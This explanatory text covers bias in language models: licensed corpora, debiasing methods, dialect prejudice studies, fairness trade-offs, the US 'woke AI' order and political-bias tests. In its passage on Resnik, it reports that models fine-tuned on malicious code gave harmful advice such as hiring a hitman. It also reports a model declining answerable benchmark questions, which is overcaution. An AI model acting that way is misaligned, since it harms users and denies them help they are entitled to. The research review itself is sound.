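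Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro met that target. But its aim was not to make the model harmless. If a criminal used K3.1 Pro to steal a hospital's records, the harm would be no smaller because another model was slightly better at hacking.

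The cuts also make models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old programs that rarely get a security review, and a model that is worse at finding flaws helps them less. But someone who can show that a flaw is exploitable has already done much of an attacker's work. The choice is easier for toxic text, because a model can learn to recognise an insult without insulting anyone.

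### Text that its owners have licensed

Both experiments changed what a model learned, but neither addressed whether the writers had agreed to have their text used for training. Kandpal and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could train a good model using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for any use. Their corpus, the Common Pile, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, computer code and American books published before 1929.

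Checking permission took a lot of human work. People often repost others' writing under a false licence, so the team left out several existing collections whose labels it did not trust. A program found web pages that carried an open licence, but sometimes the licence covered only a photograph on the page. The team then checked the thousand largest websites by hand and kept only those whose entire content was open. It also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually and transcribed their videos.

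The team trained two models with seven billion parameters each. The first was trained on a trillion tokens and beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on knowledge and programming but worse on common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. People who write about these subjects seldom attach an open licence, while governments and scientists often do. Limiting a corpus to text used with consent can therefore make it less representative of everyday life.

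The amount of available text is a bigger obstacle. To train the second model on two trillion tokens, the team had to reuse some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. The experiment shows that developers can build a useful small model this way, which is more than many people expected. It does not show that they could build a leading one. A company that says it needs unlicensed text to compete may well be right, but the argument from consent does not depend on that. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a training corpus even low wages would cost billions of dollars, and some companies could afford it.

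Even an open licence is imperfect consent. Someone who released an essay in 2010 for any use had probably never thought of language models. Many open licences also require users to credit the author, which developers cannot yet reliably do for a model's answers. Kandpal and colleagues seem right to call their corpus a first step.

### Documenting a corpus nobody can read

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that records the data's contents, collection process and intended uses. Developers who put this work off until the corpus is too large to document end up with the documentation debt that Bender and colleagues described.

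Developers cannot complete some datasheet entries for web text, because nobody knows who wrote most of the pages. Dodge and colleagues propose three kinds of information that developers can provide: where and when the pages appeared, what the text contains, and what the filters removed. Developers rarely publish the last of these, and nobody can work it out from the finished corpus alone. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's banned-word filter only because they had a version of the corpus without it.

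Much of this work does not get harder as a corpus grows. A researcher can estimate the share of pages in a given dialect from a random sample, with a margin of error of at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of pages sampled. For a sample of 100,000 pages, that is about 0.3 percentage points, whether the corpus has 365 million pages or the 9.7 billion that passed the Allen Institute's filters. Developers who have built up documentation debt can therefore still document shares like this one.

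A random sample is likely to miss rare text. If a woman's home address appears on 1,000 of 9.7 billion pages, a sample of 100,000 pages has about a one in a hundred chance of including it. A search index like the one Dodge and colleagues built for C4 can find the address, but only if someone knows to look for it. Most projects can't check every page by hand. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) calls maintaining a large, hand-curated corpus in many languages "a very expensive, time-consuming task", and corpora have grown since.

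A developer who samples the corpus before training can remove a bad filter cheaply, without retraining a model. Google had already trained large models on C4 when Dodge and colleagues examined it. OpenAI discovered only after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the corpus. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI estimated the effect on the model's test scores instead.

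Companies also have a reason not to document their training text. Copyright complaints led to the removal of some copies of the Pile, an earlier public corpus, and Kandpal and colleagues note that developers who use unlicensed text cannot freely share it. Writers could use a detailed datasheet to find out exactly whom to sue. The developers who most need to document their text therefore have the most to lose by doing so, unless the law requires it of everyone.

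## Reducing bias in a trained model

No filter removes every prejudice from a corpus, so developers also try to correct models after pre-training. Debiasing means changing a model or its outputs to reduce a measured social bias. Developers can alter the model's internal representations, train it further, or check its answers before users see them. These methods often reduce the measured bias, but researchers keep finding bias that the developers did not measure.

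### Subtracting a direction

The best-known early method for reducing bias was for word embeddings, a simpler technology than language models that gives each word a fixed vector, or list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding built from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on the vectors completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", and it also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

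To find a gender direction, the researchers took the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the main direction that these differences shared. They called it g and gave it a length of one. To correct the vector w of a word that should be neutral, they subtracted its projection on g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled w′ to length one.

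Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "she" at (1, 0), "he" at (−1, 0) and g = (1, 0). If "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), then w · g is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. The correction changes the similarity of "nurse" to "she" from 0.6 to 0, and its similarity to "he" from −0.6 to 0. The method does not neutralise words such as "queen", because gender is part of their meaning.

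An optional further step puts both words of a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", at the same distance from every neutral word. This removes some real differences in meaning, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" (to exempt from a new rule), which "grandmother" lacks.

The subtraction leaves much of the gender bias behind. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before the correction and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. A program given no information about gender sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction and about 50 per cent for random sorting. A second program, trained on 1,000 corrected words, predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy.

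This happens because real vectors in this embedding, unlike those in the two-number example, have 299 other dimensions, and the subtraction hardly changes how words relate to each other in those. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Some of these groupings don't come from stereotypes. The male words included "rookie" and "training camp", which would probably be close together anyway because both are about sport. But a program that screens résumés could use the groupings to favour men even if the word "he" never appeared in a résumé. Bolukbasi and colleagues met the target they set, but it did not cover all of this indirect bias, which they had described themselves.

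### Further training and output filters

Language models calculate a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the words around it. Developers can still subtract a direction from these vectors, and the steering in the 4chan experiment worked on a similar principle. But developers more often correct a model by training it further.

Developers can reduce bias by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of text. A developer might include every sentence about a nurse twice, once with "she" and once with "he", to bring the model's probabilities for the two pronouns closer together. This corrects the patterns in the examples but may do little about stereotypes that nobody thought to address.

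Another way is to use human ratings. The model writes answers, people rate or rank them, and a second program learns to predict the ratings. Training then adjusts the model to raise

R − βD

where R is the average predicted rating, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much that movement counts. Without D, the model can end up producing gibberish that happens to get high predicted ratings. But D also holds the model close to whatever it learned in pre-training, including prejudices.

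Developers can also train a model with written principles. A model compares answers with a document such as the Apertus charter, and training favours the answers that follow it better. The public can read and dispute a charter more easily than thousands of separate ratings, though somebody still has to decide what "fair" requires in a particular case. Written principles are also useful for measuring bias. OpenAI used its rulebook for ChatGPT to measure political bias in GPT-5 on 500 prompts and reported a 30 per cent reduction, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

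An output filter screens a model's answers without changing the model. In one version, the model writes ten answers and a second program picks the least toxic. Filters can catch slurs, but they are poorly suited to detecting unequal treatment, which appears only across many answers. A filter would not flag a hiring assistant's polite rejection of a Black applicant, even if the decision was biased.

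### Prejudice against a dialect

People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but their writing may suggest it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave twelve models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, without mentioning race. One tweet in each pair was in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", while the other version of that tweet began "I am so happy". They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as "intelligent", "lazy" and so on. Tweets that differed in subject as well as dialect produced broadly the same results.

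The models linked speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. These figures do not predict real sentences, since no court decides a case from one tweet, but they show that dialect can change a model's decision. Further tests indicated that the models were not simply reacting to any dialect or any departure from standard English.

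Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with each group.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group, African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

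The first improvement is large, but the second is small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models only against open racism because people generally recognise it but miss the hidden kind. They also warn that human feedback can widen the gap between what models say about African Americans and how they judge the dialect. The gap widened here because the open statements improved, while the hidden prejudice did not clearly get worse. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback, so it is harder to attribute the change to that training.

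In the study, larger models processed African American English better but showed stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. The newest model tested was GPT-4 from 2023, so its results are not evidence about the best models of 2026.

### Passing the test and keeping the association

People can believe in equality and still link one group with unpleasant things. Psychologists measure these links with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, wrote a version for language models that counts pairings instead. They might give a model seven words about weddings and seven about offices, and ask it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

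bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, and random answers average about 0.

In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Tests across eight models and 33,600 prompts showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 had done very well on an explicit test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and asks who did not work hard enough to keep their job. The text does not give the answer. On 98 per cent of such questions, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer.

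These associations also appeared in decisions. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to decide which workshop each member of a married couple, Julia and Ben, should lead, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. A single answer like that could be reasonable, since Julia may know more about weddings. When asked to check its own answers for bias, GPT-4 mostly failed to find any.

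The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. In 91 per cent of cases it agreed that a woman should study science, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. An employer might therefore reduce the harm by having a model assess each applicant separately instead of comparing two. This costs nothing and requires no change to the model.

Bai and colleagues caution that their decision tasks closely resemble the word test, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. The result for "black" and "white" may also have another explanation, because both words are also names of colours. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares a base model with a post-trained version. The base model linked "black" with negative words 64.1 per cent of the time and the post-trained version 91.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. But when the prompts contained racial names, the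 rate for post-trained models was 38.5 per cent.

The paper's explanation is that post-training makes a model careful about race only when it treats the words as being about race. In an ambiguous prompt, the model treats "black" as a colour and is not careful. Part of the most dramatic result may therefore reflect associations with colours rather than race, and Bai and colleagues did find weaker bias with African names. This explanation does not account for the results with the names Julia and Ben. It also suggests that training a model to ignore race can backfire, because a model has to recognise a racial stereotype to avoid it.

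There are fewer ways to reduce these hidden associations than to detect them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) surveyed the field and found that research on reducing them was still limited.

### When the correction does harm

Correcting a model can also make it worse for the people the correction is meant to protect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of reducing toxic output from GPT-2. The methods were fine-tuning on harmless text, the ten-answer filter, and two that changed the model's choice of words as it wrote.

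They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. After one of the corrections, perplexity rose to 2.1 times its former level on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any correction, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, which had an adjustable strength, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

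The researchers also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked people to compare the corrected models' continuations with GPT-2's. All the corrections reduced toxicity, but the quality of the writing declined more when the tweet was in African American English. The corrected models were especially likely to change the subject.

The cause was the labels on the training examples. All four methods relied on comments that people had labeled toxic or harmless. Many labelers did not know African American English and mistook it for abuse. Abusive comments also often name the minority they attack, so a program can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Xu and colleagues mention a Microsoft chatbot, Zo, that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

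GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and developers would not use a setting that made a model 400 times worse at reading a dialect. But the same fault can arise wherever raters misunderstand the people they are rating. This fault also adds to the harm from data filtering, since the banned-word list had already removed many pages in African American English from C4. Better labels would help, though they cost more because developers must find and pay raters who know the dialect. A developer who reduces toxicity therefore has reason to check how the corrected model handles the speech of the people the correction is meant to protect.

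### What has improved

Post-training has clearly reduced some biases. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced sentences that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. The test was done outside the companies that sell the best-known models, which makes it more persuasive than a company's own report.

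Companies report their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports bias results similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8's results were generally as good as or better than those of Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's bias scores on the question-answering benchmark were close to zero.

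This benchmark also includes questions that the text does answer, and accuracy on these fell from 88 to 81 to 72 per cent over recent versions up to Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined. Suppose a report states that the older of two colleagues deleted a file, and a manager asks who did it. A model that refuses to answer avoids repeating a stereotype about older people and computers but fails to answer a simple question, and a model that never answered anything could still get a perfect bias score.

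A low score on this benchmark also cannot rule out hidden associations, because GPT-4 did well on the ambiguous questions and still had them. The choice of test also determines whose treatment is measured. The only bias evaluation OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 is of "first-person fairness", which concerns how a chatbot treats its own users. Users would benefit from fair treatment, but this evaluation does not cover other people the model affects, such as a job applicant whom an employer uses it to assess.

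### Is bias part of what a language model is?

Pre-training gives a model people's prejudices along with their knowledge. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that nothing in this kind of training can separate the two, which would explain why bias persists after correction.

He gives three statements that are true of nurses in America today: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two merely happen to be true. Relying on the second is harmless, but a party guest who assumes that the woman in a dress is a nurse and the man in a suit is not would be stereotyping. In a corpus, all three are just patterns in which words occur together.

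Resnik does not think later correction can solve this. The raters are few, their judgments vary, and norms change. Developers also cannot push the model too far from its original state without losing useful skills, and they cannot see clearly what the correction has changed inside it. He compares the process to "squeezing a balloon", which bulges somewhere else. He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write malicious code. The models then gave harmful advice on other subjects, and one suggested that a user fed up with her husband should consider hiring a hitman.

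This example partly counts against Resnik. Malicious code and contract killing have little in common except that both are harmful. If training on one brought out the other, the model had probably learned, mostly from text, to group harmful things together. That is not surprising, because people who write about stereotypes often say that they are unfair. Resnik accepts that a model can describe such distinctions when asked, but he replies that its direct answers do not reveal how it makes other decisions. The dialect experiment supports him. So models can learn some moral distinctions from text but do not reliably apply them.

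Resnik admits that he has no formal proof. His argument also assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge, largely unselected collection of text, with no evidence from outside language. Developers now select text more carefully and train leading models on images as well, which could weaken the argument. But better text may not be enough to prevent bias. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can form new biases as they explore. For example, if a hiring agent's first two recruits from one town do well, it may keep choosing people from that town and never discover that people from elsewhere are just as good.

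### Impossible, or only beyond present methods?

Resnik says that bias is a fact about how people design these models, "and designs can be changed", although his title makes it sound inescapable. He suggests a model that keeps the settled meaning of a word separate from what people tend to say about it. Developers could then prevent the model from using what people tend to say in certain decisions, such as guessing who is a nurse. He offers this as a starting point, not a working system. His argument therefore concerns the limits of present designs and does not show that every possible language model must be biased.

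Even for present designs, he argues only that some harmful bias will remain, not how much. If post-training caused the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in their hiring tests, then it can change a bias substantially, and developers might learn to bring it closer to zero. The balloon comparison is still a fair warning, because equal interview rates for Black and White names would not show that a model treats speakers of both dialects equally.

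Resnik also considers the objection that people are biased too. He answers that people have long experience of human prejudice and have learned ways to deal with it. Many Black parents in America, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a model is worse than the human recruiter it would replace. An employer would have to test both on the same applications to find out.

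When a reviewer asked for evidence that biased models hurt people, Resnik found hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory. He replied that signs of possible harm in early tests are often enough to delay a new drug. The comparison is strongest for decisions such as sentencing, where a mistake could keep someone in prison for years, and weaker for tasks such as suggesting names for a café.

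Even if some bias is unavoidable, developers owe people protection from it. For example, a company that knows its model may judge people by their dialect can refuse to sell it for use in criminal sentencing. If the bias is unavoidable only with present methods, developers have the same duty for now and also a reason to look for better ones.

Resnik concedes that a different design might make models less useful, at least for a time. A duty to change the design would then burden everyone who relies on them. Testing for dialect prejudice is far less burdensome. Before selling a hiring assistant, a company can submit the same application in two dialects and compare the answers.

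## Measuring bias and deciding what counts as fair

A company that gives a language model the same job application in two dialects is running a small bias test. It has chosen which groups to compare, what to ask the model and how to score the answers, and must still decide how large a gap to accept. Larger tests involve the same four choices, and each depends partly on someone's values.

### Building a bias test

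Companies often report results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021). GPT-4 did well on it despite having hidden associations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question in this style. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. It can choose John, Maria or "not answerable", and "not answerable" is correct because the story doesn't say who is strong. Each story in BBQ also has a second version that supplies the missing fact.

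The designers first had to choose which groups to cover. BBQ has nine categories, including age, religion and disability, and two combinations of race with another category. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), its questions concern groups that American rules on job discrimination protect. Caste is not among the categories, so a model could demean Dalits and still get a perfect score. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists 15,960 questions on race combined with gender and 864 on sexual orientation. In a plain average over all questions, the first category would count about 18 times as much as the second. A developer can weight them differently, but any weighting implies a view about whose treatment matters more.

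Parrish and colleagues wrote the stories themselves and based each on a documented prejudice. This excludes stereotypes that the writers merely imagined, but also any prejudice that nobody has documented yet.

The score compares stereotyped answers with all the answers that name somebody:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

For questions with the missing fact left out, the designers multiply s by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. It correctly answers "unknown" 90 times, picks the stereotyped person eight times and picks the other person twice. Then s is 2 × 8/10 − 1, or 0.6, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.06, which is 6 on the usual scale from −100 to 100.

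The multiplication makes rare prejudice count for less, which is reasonable if each wrong answer does little harm but harder to defend if each one deprives somebody of a job. Answers biased in opposite directions also cancel out, so a model that insulted women in half its answers and men in the other half could score zero.

Somebody has to decide what score is good enough. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes values near zero as low bias or neutral, but a company might accept a score of 6 in a tool that drafts party invitations and reject it in one that screens tenants.

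### When a test measures something else

A test with "bias" in its name may measure how carefully a model reads. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so some of the reported differences between models may be due to chance.

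In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias and found that 32 per cent had no apparent ethical motive. Many of these were concerned with how well a system performed. Researchers also used "racial bias" for different faults, such as linking African American names with unpleasant words and marking African American English as offensive. The first fault affects people mentioned in a text and the second affects people who write, so correcting one may do nothing to correct the other. Nobody can tell whether a test measures the right thing unless researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, as Blodgett and colleagues asked them to do.

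Desai and colleagues looked for such mismatches by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The researchers measured this agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Bias benchmarks often agreed weakly, and some correlations were negative. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. The design of the test therefore seemed to affect a model's rank more than the group it covered.

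The models' ranking on BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. A model that names John as the strong one may be prejudiced, or it may have failed to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, and it can improve as models get better at reasoning, even if their prejudices stay the same.

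Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Two benchmarks may test different faults, such as insulting women and underestimating their salaries. The BBQ result also concerns its accuracy figure, not its bias score, which companies report less often. Some tests did work as their designers intended. Benchmarks for over-refusal (declining harmless requests) ranked models in roughly the opposite order to benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, as one would expect if cautious models refuse more requests of both kinds.

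In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found that widely used methods of measuring bias rank the same models differently. A company could therefore pick the test on which its model ranks best. An employer buying a hiring assistant would learn more from a test on job applications than from a general bias score.

In one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined, a model predicts from a person's race, sex, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The benchmark penalises differences between groups in the predictions, so a model that has learned about real inequality in pay may predict larger differences and score worse than one that hasn't. Better test design cannot fully solve this problem, because people disagree about what a fair prediction is when the groups really differ.

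### Why fair predictions can conflict

Suppose a government uses a model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group of claimants:

- p, the fraud rate, is the share of all claims that are fraudulent.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the model misses.
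- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claims that the model flags.

Officials want a flag to be equally reliable whoever made the claim, so they want positive predictive value to be equal across groups. Honest claimants don't want their group to affect their chance of being wrongly flagged, so they want equal false positive rates. Both demands sound fair, but algebra shows that they can conflict.

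In a group with N claims, pN are fraudulent, and the model flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Another (1 − p)N are honest, and the model flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of honest to fraudulent claims among the flagged ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging this gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017) used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

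FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different fraud rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows 1,000 claims from each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
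| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claims flagged (FPR) | 20% | 5% |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B. Officials could flag fewer of group A's claims until only 5 per cent of its honest people were flagged, as in group B. But if 80 per cent of the flags still had to be correct, the model would miss 80 per cent of the fraud in group A instead of 20 per cent. Alternatively, officials could accept a model that flags 20 per cent of honest people and misses 20 per cent of fraud in both groups. Then only half the flags in group B would be correct.

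This conflict lay behind a public argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of White defendants, so equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates.

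Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They required a given score to mean the same probability in each group, and people with the same outcome, such as defendants who do not reoffend, to have the same average score in each group. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The proof also applies to people who estimate risk, so a government can't avoid the conflict by replacing the model with caseworkers.

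### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine which kind of equality to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Choosing between the two kinds of equality therefore belongs to what Gabriel calls the normative part of the work.

The choice depends partly on what happens after a flag. Unequal false positive rates are a serious injustice if the government stops a flagged claimant's payments at once, because an honest family may be unable to pay the rent. They matter much less if an official only phones to check a date. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people, in which case a high score can be an advantage.

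Better engineering can also reduce the harm. If developers raise the PPV to 95 per cent and the model still misses 20 per cent of the fraud, the share of honest claims flagged falls from 20 to about 4 per cent in group A, and from 5 to about 1 per cent in group B. The ratio is still four to one, because it depends only on the fraud rates, but far fewer honest people face an investigation, so the theorem does not justify doing nothing.

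The fraud rates used in the equation may also be wrong. If investigators have searched group A's claims more thoroughly, they will have recorded more fraud there even if both groups cheat equally often. The apparent conflict would then come partly from bad data. Officials could check this by investigating a random sample of claims from each group.

### The American order against "woke AI"

Politicians disagree about what counts as bias. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, be neutral and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of its examples of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in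 pictures.

The order's account of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias partly by historical inequalities of power. Under both approaches, a hiring assistant should not favour White names. In the test by Gao and colleagues, newer models favoured Black names. The order would treat this as discrimination, but the definition used by Gallegos and colleagues might not. The approaches also differ on whether a developer who corrects for systemic racism is removing a bias or adding one.

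Brookings, an American think tank, describes Trump's view as the inverse of President Biden's, who had warned in his order that AI could deepen existing inequalities. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said when signing his order that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The order is milder than these remarks. It covers only what the government buys, and it allows developers to build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. To that extent, the order resembles a disclosure requirement more than a ban on values.

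In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. Sellers must provide basic documents about a model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo sets no passing score, so sellers largely choose both the test and the threshold. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

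The wording has kept changing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, named DEI as a forbidden dogma in its draft contract terms of March 2026. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft dropped that example but made the duty stricter, requiring sellers to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected to several parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

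The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly leaves that phrase out. It asks sellers for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually, but lets the government test them for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A day later, the Pentagon issued templates for enforcing the original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling the same model to GSA and the Pentagon must now meet two descriptions of neutrality.

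### Testing for political even-handedness

Developers have written their own tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair taking opposing sides of an issue. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test separately records refusals and how often the model acknowledges opposing views.

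In a test of even-handedness that Anthropic ran in late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. One of those two Anthropic models graded the answers. Anthropic also ran its own models with their system prompts but GPT-5 without one, which may have affected the comparison. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Anthropic's grader 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time.

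Graders can agree and still be wrong, and their disagreements can involve values. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader who thinks neutrality means avoiding offence might pass that pair, while one who thinks it means helping both sides equally would not.

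OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different definition of bias. Its test has five questions on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model loses marks for giving political opinions as its own, amplifying the user's anger, dismissing the user's view, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, or refusing without good reason. A model that passionately endorsed gun control to one user and gun rights to another could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's.

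OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in those that are. A rate of 0.01 per cent would also still mean 100,000 biased answers in every billion.

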